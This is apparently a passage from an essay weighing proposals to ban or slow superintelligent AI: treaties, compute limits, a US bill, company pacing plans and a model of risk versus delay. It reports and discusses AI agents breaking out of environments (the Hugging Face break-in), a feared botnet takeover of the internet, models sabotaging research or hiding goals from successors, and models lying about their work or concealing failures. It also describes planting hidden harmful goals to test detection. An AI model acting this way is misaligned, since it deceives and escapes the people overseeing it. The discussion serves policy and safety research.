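- Further training of a finished model, including one that predates the agreement, would have a lower ceiling of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

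These limits are below the amount of computing used to train advanced models in 2025, let alone 2026. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. Both models were close to the most advanced of their time. The limits are guesses, and Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to revise them.

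Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect ordinary people. At their full rated speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. They would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit above which training runs would be banned, so a large secret run on a small cluster would be impractical. But they would pass 10<sup>22</sup>, the threshold above which runs would need approval, in about a week. The chip rule would therefore do much more to enforce the ban on large runs than to enforce the approval requirement for medium-sized ones.

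The limits on research are more unusual. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on the methods that produce leading models, such as new neural network designs and training techniques, along with research that would help people evade inspection. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but consider them unavoidable. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP now would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without telling anyone. Eventually a home computer would be enough. A single discovery can also match years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven. A very different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

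People could keep using existing models. The draft explicitly exempts specialised systems, such as software for self-driving cars, so developers could still build them. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so most scientists would notice no change. Those with the skills would face drastic change, since governments would interview them and monitor their work.

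The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto changes to it. Enforcement would begin with sanctions and could escalate to disrupting another country's project. Whether rival states would accept these terms and keep to them is a large, separate question. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist yet and propose starting with smaller steps.

They also admit that a system for tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is worse, because an AI company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off or impossible, the surveillance would do harm with no benefit to offset it.

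### Whether a 10 percent chance of extinction is enough

Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and that this alone should persuade governments to agree to a halt. Nuclear regulators already demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

The estimate is debatable. In one survey they cite, 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most gave less. But a halt that made sense at 10 percent would probably make sense at 5 percent too, so the case for one doesn't depend much on the exact number.

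The comparison with nuclear power is incomplete because governments that forbid superintelligence can't be sure that nobody will build it, and there may be no other way to get its benefits. When a regulator refuses to license a reactor, nobody builds it, and people get their electricity from other sources.

Suppose the chance of extinction is *p* if development continues as it is, and *q* if governments impose a halt. The halt is worthwhile if the difference, *p* − *q*, outweighs whatever people lose by waiting. The 10 percent figure is only an estimate of *p*. The case for a halt also requires that the halt works, that the losses from waiting are acceptable, and that building a superintelligence becomes safer in the meantime.

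Whether a halt lowers the risk of extinction depends on what researchers learn during it and what happens if it breaks down. As an invented example, suppose the halt has an even chance of lasting until researchers have cut the risk from 10 percent to 2 percent, and that the risk stays at 10 percent if it breaks down earlier. The overall risk, *q*, is then half of 2 percent plus half of 10 percent, or 6 percent. That is four percentage points lower than without the halt, equivalent to 320 million fewer expected deaths among 8 billion people. Now suppose instead that a broken halt allows a secret project, whose developers care little about safety, to build superintelligence first, with a 20 percent risk. Then *q* is 11 percent, and the halt has made extinction more likely. If researchers learn nothing during the halt and its breakdown does not raise the risk, *q* is 10 percent and the halt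 has only postponed the danger.

A longer halt gives researchers more time but is also more likely to break down. If the chance of a breakdown were 2 percent each year, the halt would have a 33 percent chance of breaking down within 20 years and a 64 percent chance within 50.

Waiting would also do harm. Scher and colleagues mention lost benefits from AI, damage to industry and financial markets, and the loss of America's technological lead. If a superintelligence could cure diseases, delaying it would also mean that people died of those diseases in the meantime. How to count those deaths is one of the main disagreements between Scher and colleagues and opponents of delay.

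Yudkowsky and Soares can justify a halt that achieves less, because they think the danger is much greater. If building a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, then a 20-year halt gives everyone up to 20 more years of life, even if researchers learn nothing and the halt then collapses. That reasoning fails if the chance of extinction is 10 percent, because a halt in which researchers learned nothing would mostly postpone the 90 percent chance of a good outcome. Scher and colleagues argue elsewhere in their paper that a halt could work and that the extra time would help. Their case for a ban depends on those arguments, because their extinction estimate isn't enough to support it alone.

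### *A Narrow Path* and the line it draws

ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies for a ban on superintelligence, published its own plan, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. The plan assumes that AI could cause extinction and proposes measures to prevent this for at least 20 years. First, countries would pass laws to stop anyone from building a superintelligence during that time. International institutions would then keep rivalry between countries from undoing the laws. Finally, scientists would learn to measure intelligence and to design powerful AI that stays under human control.

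*Critique of The Narrow Path* (starship006, 2024) lists four conditions that the national laws would have to meet, then argues that they would be expensive and unpopular. AIs must not improve other AIs. They must not be able to break out of the environment they run in. No AI may be "unbounded", which roughly means that its developers can't show in advance what it is unable to do. The laws must also limit general intelligence enough to keep AI from becoming superhuman.

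The rule against AIs improving AIs drew the most objections. In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one reader said the rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. *A Narrow Path* limits the rule to AI that comes out of mathematical optimisation, so it would not cover software that people write by hand. The reader answered that this still covers nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. That seems right, and the rule would now also forbid the way the leading companies do much of their own research. The Hugging Face break-in has made the second condition outdated in the same way.

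Another reader thought the plan's main weakness was that governments can't easily stop algorithms from improving by regulating large data centres. The draft treaty's ban on research is meant to address this problem, but it would restrict scientific freedom much more than regulating data centres would.

Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, said in the podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* that he expected superintelligence or something close to it within three to 15 years. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act at once and not wait for another warning shot. By then, his group had turned to lawmakers. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* mentions draft bills for Britain and the United States, and in September 2026 *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that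 bills in both countries sought a ban.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar unveiled the American bill on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary, describes this as similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and says offending companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also have to seek agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere else.

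Some people who build AI support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The Republican majority in Congress is unlikely to pass the bill.

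The bill defines superintelligence broadly. According to the sponsors' summary, the definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people at many tasks is much easier than greatly exceeding them at nearly all tasks, and is closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI). On 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the permanent ban might apply to a product that was already on the market.

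A further rule reaches well below even that definition. The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one. They include the ability to do the following:

- automate AI research or greatly speed it up
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers
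- give significant help with designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions

The main criticism of the bill is that it would outlaw the leading AI systems now in use. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their account, existing models have at least two of the forbidden traits. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The bill also mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, but never defines it.

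Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. In a television interview recorded in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he described the target as AI so powerful that people can't control it or turn it off. Neither remark answers the criticism, because a ban can leave most AI alone and still cover every leading model, and the rule on precursors applies even to systems that people can turn off. The sponsors' summary offers a better reply, which is that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. A company might therefore be able to keep a model by removing the forbidden trait. That would be difficult, though, when the same programming skill lets a model repair software, break into it and speed up AI research.

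In November, Casar suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the original bill, so the skinny bill still needs a definition of what it would ban.

Supporters of a long postponement could answer Reason more directly. If nobody knows where the danger begins, a cautious limit will probably fall below some existing systems, as the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty does. But the treaty would let people keep using existing models, whereas the bill would make it a crime to possess one that had a precursor trait. Changing the bill to match the treaty on this point would remove much of Reason's objection.

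It would also leave a problem that was less pressing in 2025, when Scher and colleagues warned that a ban on training would not be enough once AI could do a large part of AI research. Reason reports that in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration. A government that left such models in use would have to rely on its ban on research to keep them from helping to build better ones. Adopting the treaty's rules now would therefore achieve less than in 2025, and rules strict enough to make up the difference would be more like the Sanders and Casar bill.

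### How long, and what comes afterwards

Supporters of postponement disagree about when it should end.

| Proposal | Length | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | As long as necessary, potentially decades | Proven methods of alignment, controls on misuse, and a cautious project under global monitoring |
| *A Narrow Path* | At least 20 years | A science of powerful AI that stays under human control |
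| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No fixed length | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Sanders and Casar | Permanent for superintelligence, temporary for other advanced AI | New federal rules, for the temporary part only |

The long periods come from uncertainty about how hard it is to prevent misalignment. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. They want governments to prepare for a much longer one because five years might not be enough, and leaders could always end it sooner. Even if alignment proved easy, they think governments would need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. By contrast, a plan to race ahead of China and then use the lead for safety might leave only a couple of months, as Scher said in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

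One objection to postponing is that AI might do the alignment research quickly itself. Scher and colleagues think this could work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but they wouldn't rely on it. An AI roughly as capable as a person may not be able to solve alignment quickly. A more capable one would have a better chance, but people would have to trust its answers before they had learned how to make it trustworthy.

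Most of these people still want the technology eventually. Scher and colleagues use the word "premature" in their title and write about ensuring that superintelligence is beneficial when someone eventually builds it. ControlAI looks forward to an end to disease and extreme poverty, with AI under human control, though Miotti wants AI to remain a tool and never become a "successor species". Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, also wants to prevent the development of both AGI and superintelligence and build more limited tools instead. The permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill has no provision for ending it, although a later Congress could repeal it.

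The conditions for ending a halt are the least developed part of the case. Scher and colleagues would look for an alignment field with a record of several years of solving the problems it takes on. That record would have to come from systems weaker than a superintelligence, and part of the reason for the ban is that methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones. If success with weaker systems counts as evidence, researchers might be able to collect enough of it in less than decades; otherwise, no amount of waiting will produce the record. A good enough theory might let researchers judge whether a superintelligence would be safe before building it, as engineers can calculate whether a new bridge will stand before anyone drives over it. ControlAI hopes for a science of that kind, but nobody can say whether it would take 20 years or 100 to develop.

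## The case for slowing down now, and what the time would buy

People who want to postpone superintelligence for decades have trouble saying what would end the wait. Others ask for less time and would let development continue, but slowly enough for researchers to study each model before companies build the next. Their case depends on how much a year or two of research would improve safety, which nobody has measured.

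### What Amodei proposes

Amodei and his co-founders started Anthropic on the idea that a company could build AI carefully, succeed commercially and draw its rivals into safer habits. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the risks now required more than this. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

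Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, describes how the acceleration could lead to full recursive self-improvement, with no human help. Anthropic said this had not happened and was not inevitable. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* quotes unimpressed critics, including Giansiracusa, who took the growing share of code that AI writes as a sign that the technology was helpful and saw no cause for concern. METR's later estimate that the rate of improvement had doubled is harder to dismiss, but a doubling is still far from a runaway process.

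Many supporters of a slowdown want one that would still leave progress very fast. In a debate collected in the blogger Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the employees' letter, said he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Without a slowdown, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond expects that once AI does all the work of AI research, there will be at least one leap every 24 hours as large as those that recently took three to six months. He would put artificial gaps between the leaps so that safety research and the rest of society could catch up.

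Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-level access to check its promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of these agreements could be legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

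In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. Congress may be more receptive from January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the Democrats may get a chilly response from the White House.

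### Why 2026 and not 2023

Amodei thinks that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment.

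This is probably right about some kinds of research. Nobody could have investigated why a group of agents attacks the wrong target before such agents existed. But much of what supporters want to do with the time does not require capable models. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the letter, listed his priorities in the debate that Mowshowitz collected. He wants better methods for seeing what happens inside a model, AI systems that do alignment research, and detailed investigations of individual incidents. He also wants well-funded, experienced independent auditors, ways of governing superintelligence, and better defences against biological threats. Governments could have started on the last three in 2023. In an earlier debate, a commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* pointed out that even the need for larger models was in dispute.

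A company could also use Amodei's reasoning to put off slowing down indefinitely, because if more capable models are better to study, next year's will be better than this year's. To argue for slowing down now, he must also claim that the next models will be too dangerous to build at the present speed. He does so in his botnet forecast, but that forecast is one person's estimate.

### Restraint at every stage

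Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, has set out a framework that shows where slowing down fits. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three abilities that safe development depends on:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop each new level of AI safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development would be.
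- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

Restraint alone only postpones the danger, and without risk evaluation nobody knows when to use it. But safety progress takes time, even if AI systems do most of the alignment research, so a company that can't slow down may reach the next level of AI capability before it is ready. Carlsmith thinks some opponents of restraint don't address this problem. If they admit that slowing down might be humanity's only way to survive, he argues, then their plan is "to die" in that situation.

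Carlsmith would apply the limits again at each new level of AI ability, rather than have one long pause in which researchers solve alignment before the race resumes. Companies could go on once they had met the standard for the next level. That standard could change with circumstances. For example, it might make sense to accept more risk if projects outside the system were catching up. A complete halt would be simpler, but Carlsmith doubts that it could last for decades. He therefore wants researchers to work on real AI systems while the restraint lasts.

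Carlsmith also offers a rough test of when to stop waiting. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent. If a safe superintelligence would end both, another year of delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The low end applies if the survival of civilisation matters most, and the high end if the survival of people now alive does. Bostrom makes the comparison for people now alive in a 2026 paper on timing. By either standard, a year of research that cut the risk from 10 percent to 8 would be worth the delay, but a later year that cut it from 2 percent to 1.95 would not.

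Carlsmith expects the early years of a slowdown to pass this test, though perhaps not decades of it. For the same reason, he criticises people who would keep a halt in place until someone had a formal proof of safety, since the decision should depend on how fast the risk is falling rather than on near-certainty.

Some people think a company should stop now even if no other does. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued in August that the situation had become so dangerous that it was irrational for anyone to work on making the leading models more capable, and that if one company stopped, others could stop more easily. Mowshowitz did not yet agree but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

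### A ten-year version

The AI Futures Project has a more ambitious plan, called Plan A. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, when companies would otherwise have built it in 2030.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the two governments make their deal in 2029. All AI research becomes public, so each country can see what the others are doing and enforce the limits. Dozens of companies then catch up with the leaders and improve their models slowly. Each country also deliberately leaves its chips vulnerable to destruction by the others, so that none can gain by breaking the deal and racing ahead. *AI 2040* calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

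The planners oppose a race to superintelligence, even for the side that would win it. They don't expect people to keep control of a superintelligence developed in a hurry. Like Scher and colleagues, they worry that if people did keep control, a tiny group would hold it. Secrecy makes this more likely, which is one reason to publish the research.

The group wrote the plan as a detailed story because it thinks most AI policies turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed. One reader applied the same test to Plan A in a comment on the announcement, arguing that a government that believed in superintelligence would probably take over the AI companies rather than leave something so dangerous in private hands.

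### Four ways to slow American companies

Plan A begins with an international deal, which could take years. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, covers what the US government could do alone. It contains four options, with example numbers that the group calls tentative:

- The government could order a temporary pause by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.
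- It could set minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for published safety research. At most 5 percent would be left for making models more capable.
- It could let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- It could cap the risk that each company takes, for example at 1 percent existential risk a month, as estimated by outside assessors.

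The group would start with the simplest measures and work towards the cap on risk, choosing either the minimum shares or the nine-month lag along the way. A pause needs little preparation, but companies could use it to stockpile training data, and their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run their existing models.

Under the minimum shares, regulators would have to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable, and much research does both. The publication rule avoids this problem because a company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay for the work and then have to give the results to its competitors. If the rule were too strict, though, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments, making the experiments less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a share of about 5 percent and raising it once the rules work.

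The nine-month lag would matter most if AI were greatly speeding up AI research. People who doubt that it will would lose little by accepting the rule. The lag would also delay when a model could sabotage research or secretly pass its own aims to its successor.

A cap on risk comes closest to what the group wants, because it rewards companies for anything that makes them safer. A company that caught a model misbehaving would have a reason to withdraw it, not just to develop the next one more slowly. But the cap would depend entirely on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use the assessors to punish a company it disliked.

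The 1 percent figure comes from an example in which AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive work. The group supposes that this pace would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and guesses that a cap could reduce the chance to about 40 percent. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, their combined risk would be 1 − 0.99<sup>54</sup>, or about 42 percent, which is close to the 40 percent target. But slowing down lengthens the period, and over 30 months the same monthly risk would add up to about 60 percent, so a real cap would have to account for the length of the slowdown.

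Even 1 percent a month is enormous by the standards of other industries. The group points out that the US aviation regulator requires the chance of a catastrophic failure to stay below one in a billion per hour of flight.

Its members are confident that aggressive pacing should begin when AI fully automates software engineering. Their median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Some think starting today would clearly do good, while others expect little or no benefit. But all of them would try a moderate version now so that companies and regulators could learn how to run it.

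### How much safety a year could buy

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned the AI Futures Project's example into a mathematical model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). He asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly risk and the delay. In the model, a company divides its compute among serving customers (45 percent at full speed), improving its models (50 percent) and safety research (5 percent).

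The danger from AI models includes state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the risk from operating a model of a given ability, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the risk from advancing to a stronger model, and it depends on the size of the advance, not its speed. A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard continues because people go on using the current model. A company that merely advances more slowly still takes the same steps, and it spends more months exposed to each model. Slowing down therefore makes catastrophe more likely unless something else improves.

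What can improve is safety knowledge, which Gan treats as a stock that grows with research and protects every later model. The hazard at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e<sup>−S</sup>

where S is the stock of knowledge. Each time S grows by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the hazard halves.

The most capable model in the scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month if nobody had learned anything about safety. (A hazard rate can exceed 1. If this one stayed constant, it would mean a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month.) Gan sets the ceiling for all three companies together at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent each. The arithmetic then goes as follows:

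1. Dividing 2.82 by 0.0492 gives about 57, so safety knowledge must cut the hazard by a factor of 57.
2. Since 2<sup>5.8</sup> is about 57, this takes 5.8 halvings.
3. With all compute devoted to safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months, so 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2 months.
4. Development may last no more than 30 months, made up of 18 months at full speed and 12 months of delay, which is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up.

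The 17.2 months fit into the 30, but if safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take more than 30 months and no rule could satisfy both promises. Extra compute doesn't help much. Raising safety research's share of compute from 5 to 100 percent gives it 20 times as much compute but speeds up learning only 2.74 times, because Gan assumes that returns diminish and that some learning needs no dedicated compute.

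A company can't put all its compute into safety research and develop its models at the same time, so 57 percent is a minimum. Gan's workable policy needs 69 percent. Under that policy, the company puts all its compute into safety research for a year, then develops its models at the original pace, a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so keeping that pace takes one eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. The chance of catastrophe is then 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The gain may be larger than this difference, because the 75 percent figure is based on more productive research than the 8 percent figure.

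Customers would receive nothing from the company for 30 months. Over five years, though, they would lose only 13 percent of the value of its services, because AI and compute would both have grown so much by the end. If a regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan's main estimate, the company could instead spend 7.5 months on safety alone and then share its compute among all three uses. That would also leave an 8 percent risk, but customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years' services and about half of the first two years'.

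### Where the numbers come from

These results are more exact than their inputs. The AI Futures Project offered the 75 and 40 percent figures "for the sake of example". Gan treated the improvement as the effect of a one-year pause at the start and worked backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be. For the forecasters' guess to be right, a month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. No experiment supports that figure. Since the forecasters already assumed that a slowdown would help a great deal, the model can't also be evidence that it would.

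Other estimates of the starting risk are much lower. Gan cites one group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. Gan lowers the ceiling along with the starting risk, so safety research must be just as productive as before. A regulator might instead leave the ceiling unchanged. If the risk at full speed were then 10 percent and research were equally productive, the same formula would give a minimum of about six months of full safety effort instead of 17.

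Gan's assumption that what researchers learn from today's models will also help keep much stronger ones safe may matter more. If half of that knowledge became useless, Gan's policy would fail even if researchers were as productive as Gan assumes. This is a serious possibility and part of why others want a ban. Gan also assumes that companies obey the rules and that the danger ends when AI surpasses the top experts.

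The structure of the argument still holds. A month of delay is worthwhile if the knowledge gained in it removes more future danger than people face while waiting. Amodei's "year or two" and Carlsmith's yearly test both depend on this comparison, but neither includes a measurement of how much danger the knowledge would remove.

### When a pause helps and when it hurts

At the start of Gan's 18 months, the current model adds only 0.00235 to the total hazard each month, so waiting adds almost no danger. Near the end, waiting is dangerous because the model in use is dangerous, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

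An early pause helps even if researchers learn nothing from it. The company's compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company then moves through the later stages faster and spends less time exposed to each dangerous model. A one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 70. Starting the same pause after about month 13 raises the risk, because a year with a dangerous model adds more risk than the faster finish removes.

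The 13-month limit applies only to a pause that produces no safety knowledge. If researchers learn about safety during the pause, it can start later and still help. In a simpler version of the model, in which development resumes at its old pace, pausing stops being worthwhile at about month 16 with the usual amount of safety research, or nearly month 17 if the company moves its research compute into safety.

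The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late, when smarter AI systems can help with alignment. felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly argues for moving slowly through the critical window, when efforts to reduce risk achieve the most. Gan tested a version of this idea and found that the best time to pause was still the beginning, even if safety research became three times as productive during the 18 months. If half the early knowledge also faded, the best start moved to month 9.2, but the later start lowered the final risk only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

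Waiting for the ideal moment therefore gains little in this scenario, while missing it could be harmful. Gan also compared the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum compute shares lowered the risk in every case, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. A lag on the models used for research, which causes most of its delay late in the period, had effects ranging from lowering the risk by 36 points to raising it by 12.

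All of this has little bearing on slowing down in December 2026, because Gan's timeline starts when AI fully automates software engineering. Most of the AI Futures Project's forecasts put that later.

### What happens to the spare chips

Chips and methods keep improving during a pause. If companies can't use these improvements to build better models, they accumulate, and progress may be much faster once the pause ends. This unused potential is called a compute overhang. The AI Futures Project compares it to dry tinder and worries most about international agreements, which could last long enough for a large overhang to build up. Carlsmith adds that sudden progress after a pause could harm a society that had not had time to adapt.

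In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months and research speeds up with its square root. After a year's pause, a company that again put half its compute into research would advance twice as fast as before from the same starting point. Gan treats this as a benefit, since the company spends less time with each dangerous model, and includes no extra risk from hurrying. But Amodei wants to slow down because companies need time to check each model before they build the next. If a hurried advance is more dangerous than a careful one of the same size, catching up quickly could add risk, as Gan acknowledges. The finding that a pause helps even when nobody learns anything is therefore the weakest of the results.

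The same growth in compute makes a company safer if it holds to its old pace and spends the surplus on safety. These are the results for a pause of one year at or near the start:

| Use of compute during the pause | Use of compute afterwards | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | Half for research throughout | 75 percent |
| Anything, but safety research achieves nothing | Half for research, at a faster pace | About 70 percent |
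| Research share moves to safety | Half for research, at a faster pace | 20 percent |
| Research share moves to safety | Old pace, with spare compute for customers | 15 percent |
| Everything goes to safety | Old pace, with spare compute for safety | 2 percent |

All of these figures except those in the second row assume that safety research is as productive as in Gan's main estimate. A law that only ordered a pause would not determine which row a company ended up in. To get the better results, the law would also have to control how fast companies moved after the pause, when they would have the most unused capacity and the strongest reason to hurry.

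### Who would design the slowdown

In September OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan, which made some critics more suspicious of it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. Slowing all developers equally tends to keep the leader ahead, and Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

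Karpf's sharpest criticism is of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth as much for similar work would eventually apply for those jobs, while evaluators who earned the same would depend on people with money in the company. He expects them to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

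But without outside evaluators, the public has only the company's word. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei as admitting that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators appointed and paid by a government would address both concerns better than evaluators invited by the company.

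Amodei has since moved somewhat closer to his critics' views. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that a federal law should set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. Mowshowitz agrees with all of this but finds Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". He also objects that a company makes everyone go faster when it tries to lead the industry in safety by leading it in capability.

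Karpf's argument is about who should write and enforce the rules, so someone could accept it completely and still want a slowdown, as long as a government designed it. The argument does give a reason to prefer some of the AI Futures Project's options to others. An auditor can count the chips a company uses to serve customers and get the same number whoever benefits, while an estimate of existential risk is much easier to skew in someone's favor.

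Companies could also waste the time without any bad intentions. In Gan's model, safety knowledge would grow at half its usual speed under a pause that sent all compute to customers. And if safety research achieved nothing, some slowdowns would raise the chance of catastrophe, by 5.4 percentage points for minimum compute shares and 16.8 for a lag on research models.

### Measuring whether safety research works

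Amodei thinks today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. A regulator would need to know how productive it is, and in particular the lowest value the evidence has not ruled out. In Gan's scenario, the promises can be kept if a month of research at the usual level removes at least 5.8 percent of later danger, but not if it removes less than about 4.8 percent. Gan's main estimate is 8.3 percent. A measurement would have to be accurate to about one percentage point a month to distinguish between these two cases.

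Researchers can't count AI takeovers, so they would have to start with failures that happen often enough to measure, such as agents that break out of test environments or lie about what they have done. They could record how often a model does these things in tests it does not recognise as tests, spend a known amount of effort making it safer, then record the rate again. Repeating this with different amounts of effort would show how quickly the returns on safety work diminish.

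The more important experiment would be to apply the methods developed on the old model to the next one, without further work, and measure how much of the improvement remained. If nearly all of it carried over through several generations of models, the case for starting early and building up knowledge before the dangerous period would be strong. If most of it disappeared each time, a year of research on today's models would achieve little, and governments would have to choose between slowing down again at every stage and not building the most dangerous models at all.

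Even a method that halves the number of small failures may do nothing about a rare one that a capable model hides, and training against visible failures might teach a model to conceal them. Researchers could test whether their methods catch hidden failures by having one team secretly plant a harmful goal in a model and asking another team to find and remove it. The second team's success rate, and whether it held up as models grew more capable, would be better evidence about the value of an extra year than any estimate now in use.

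## The case against delay and what each year of waiting costs

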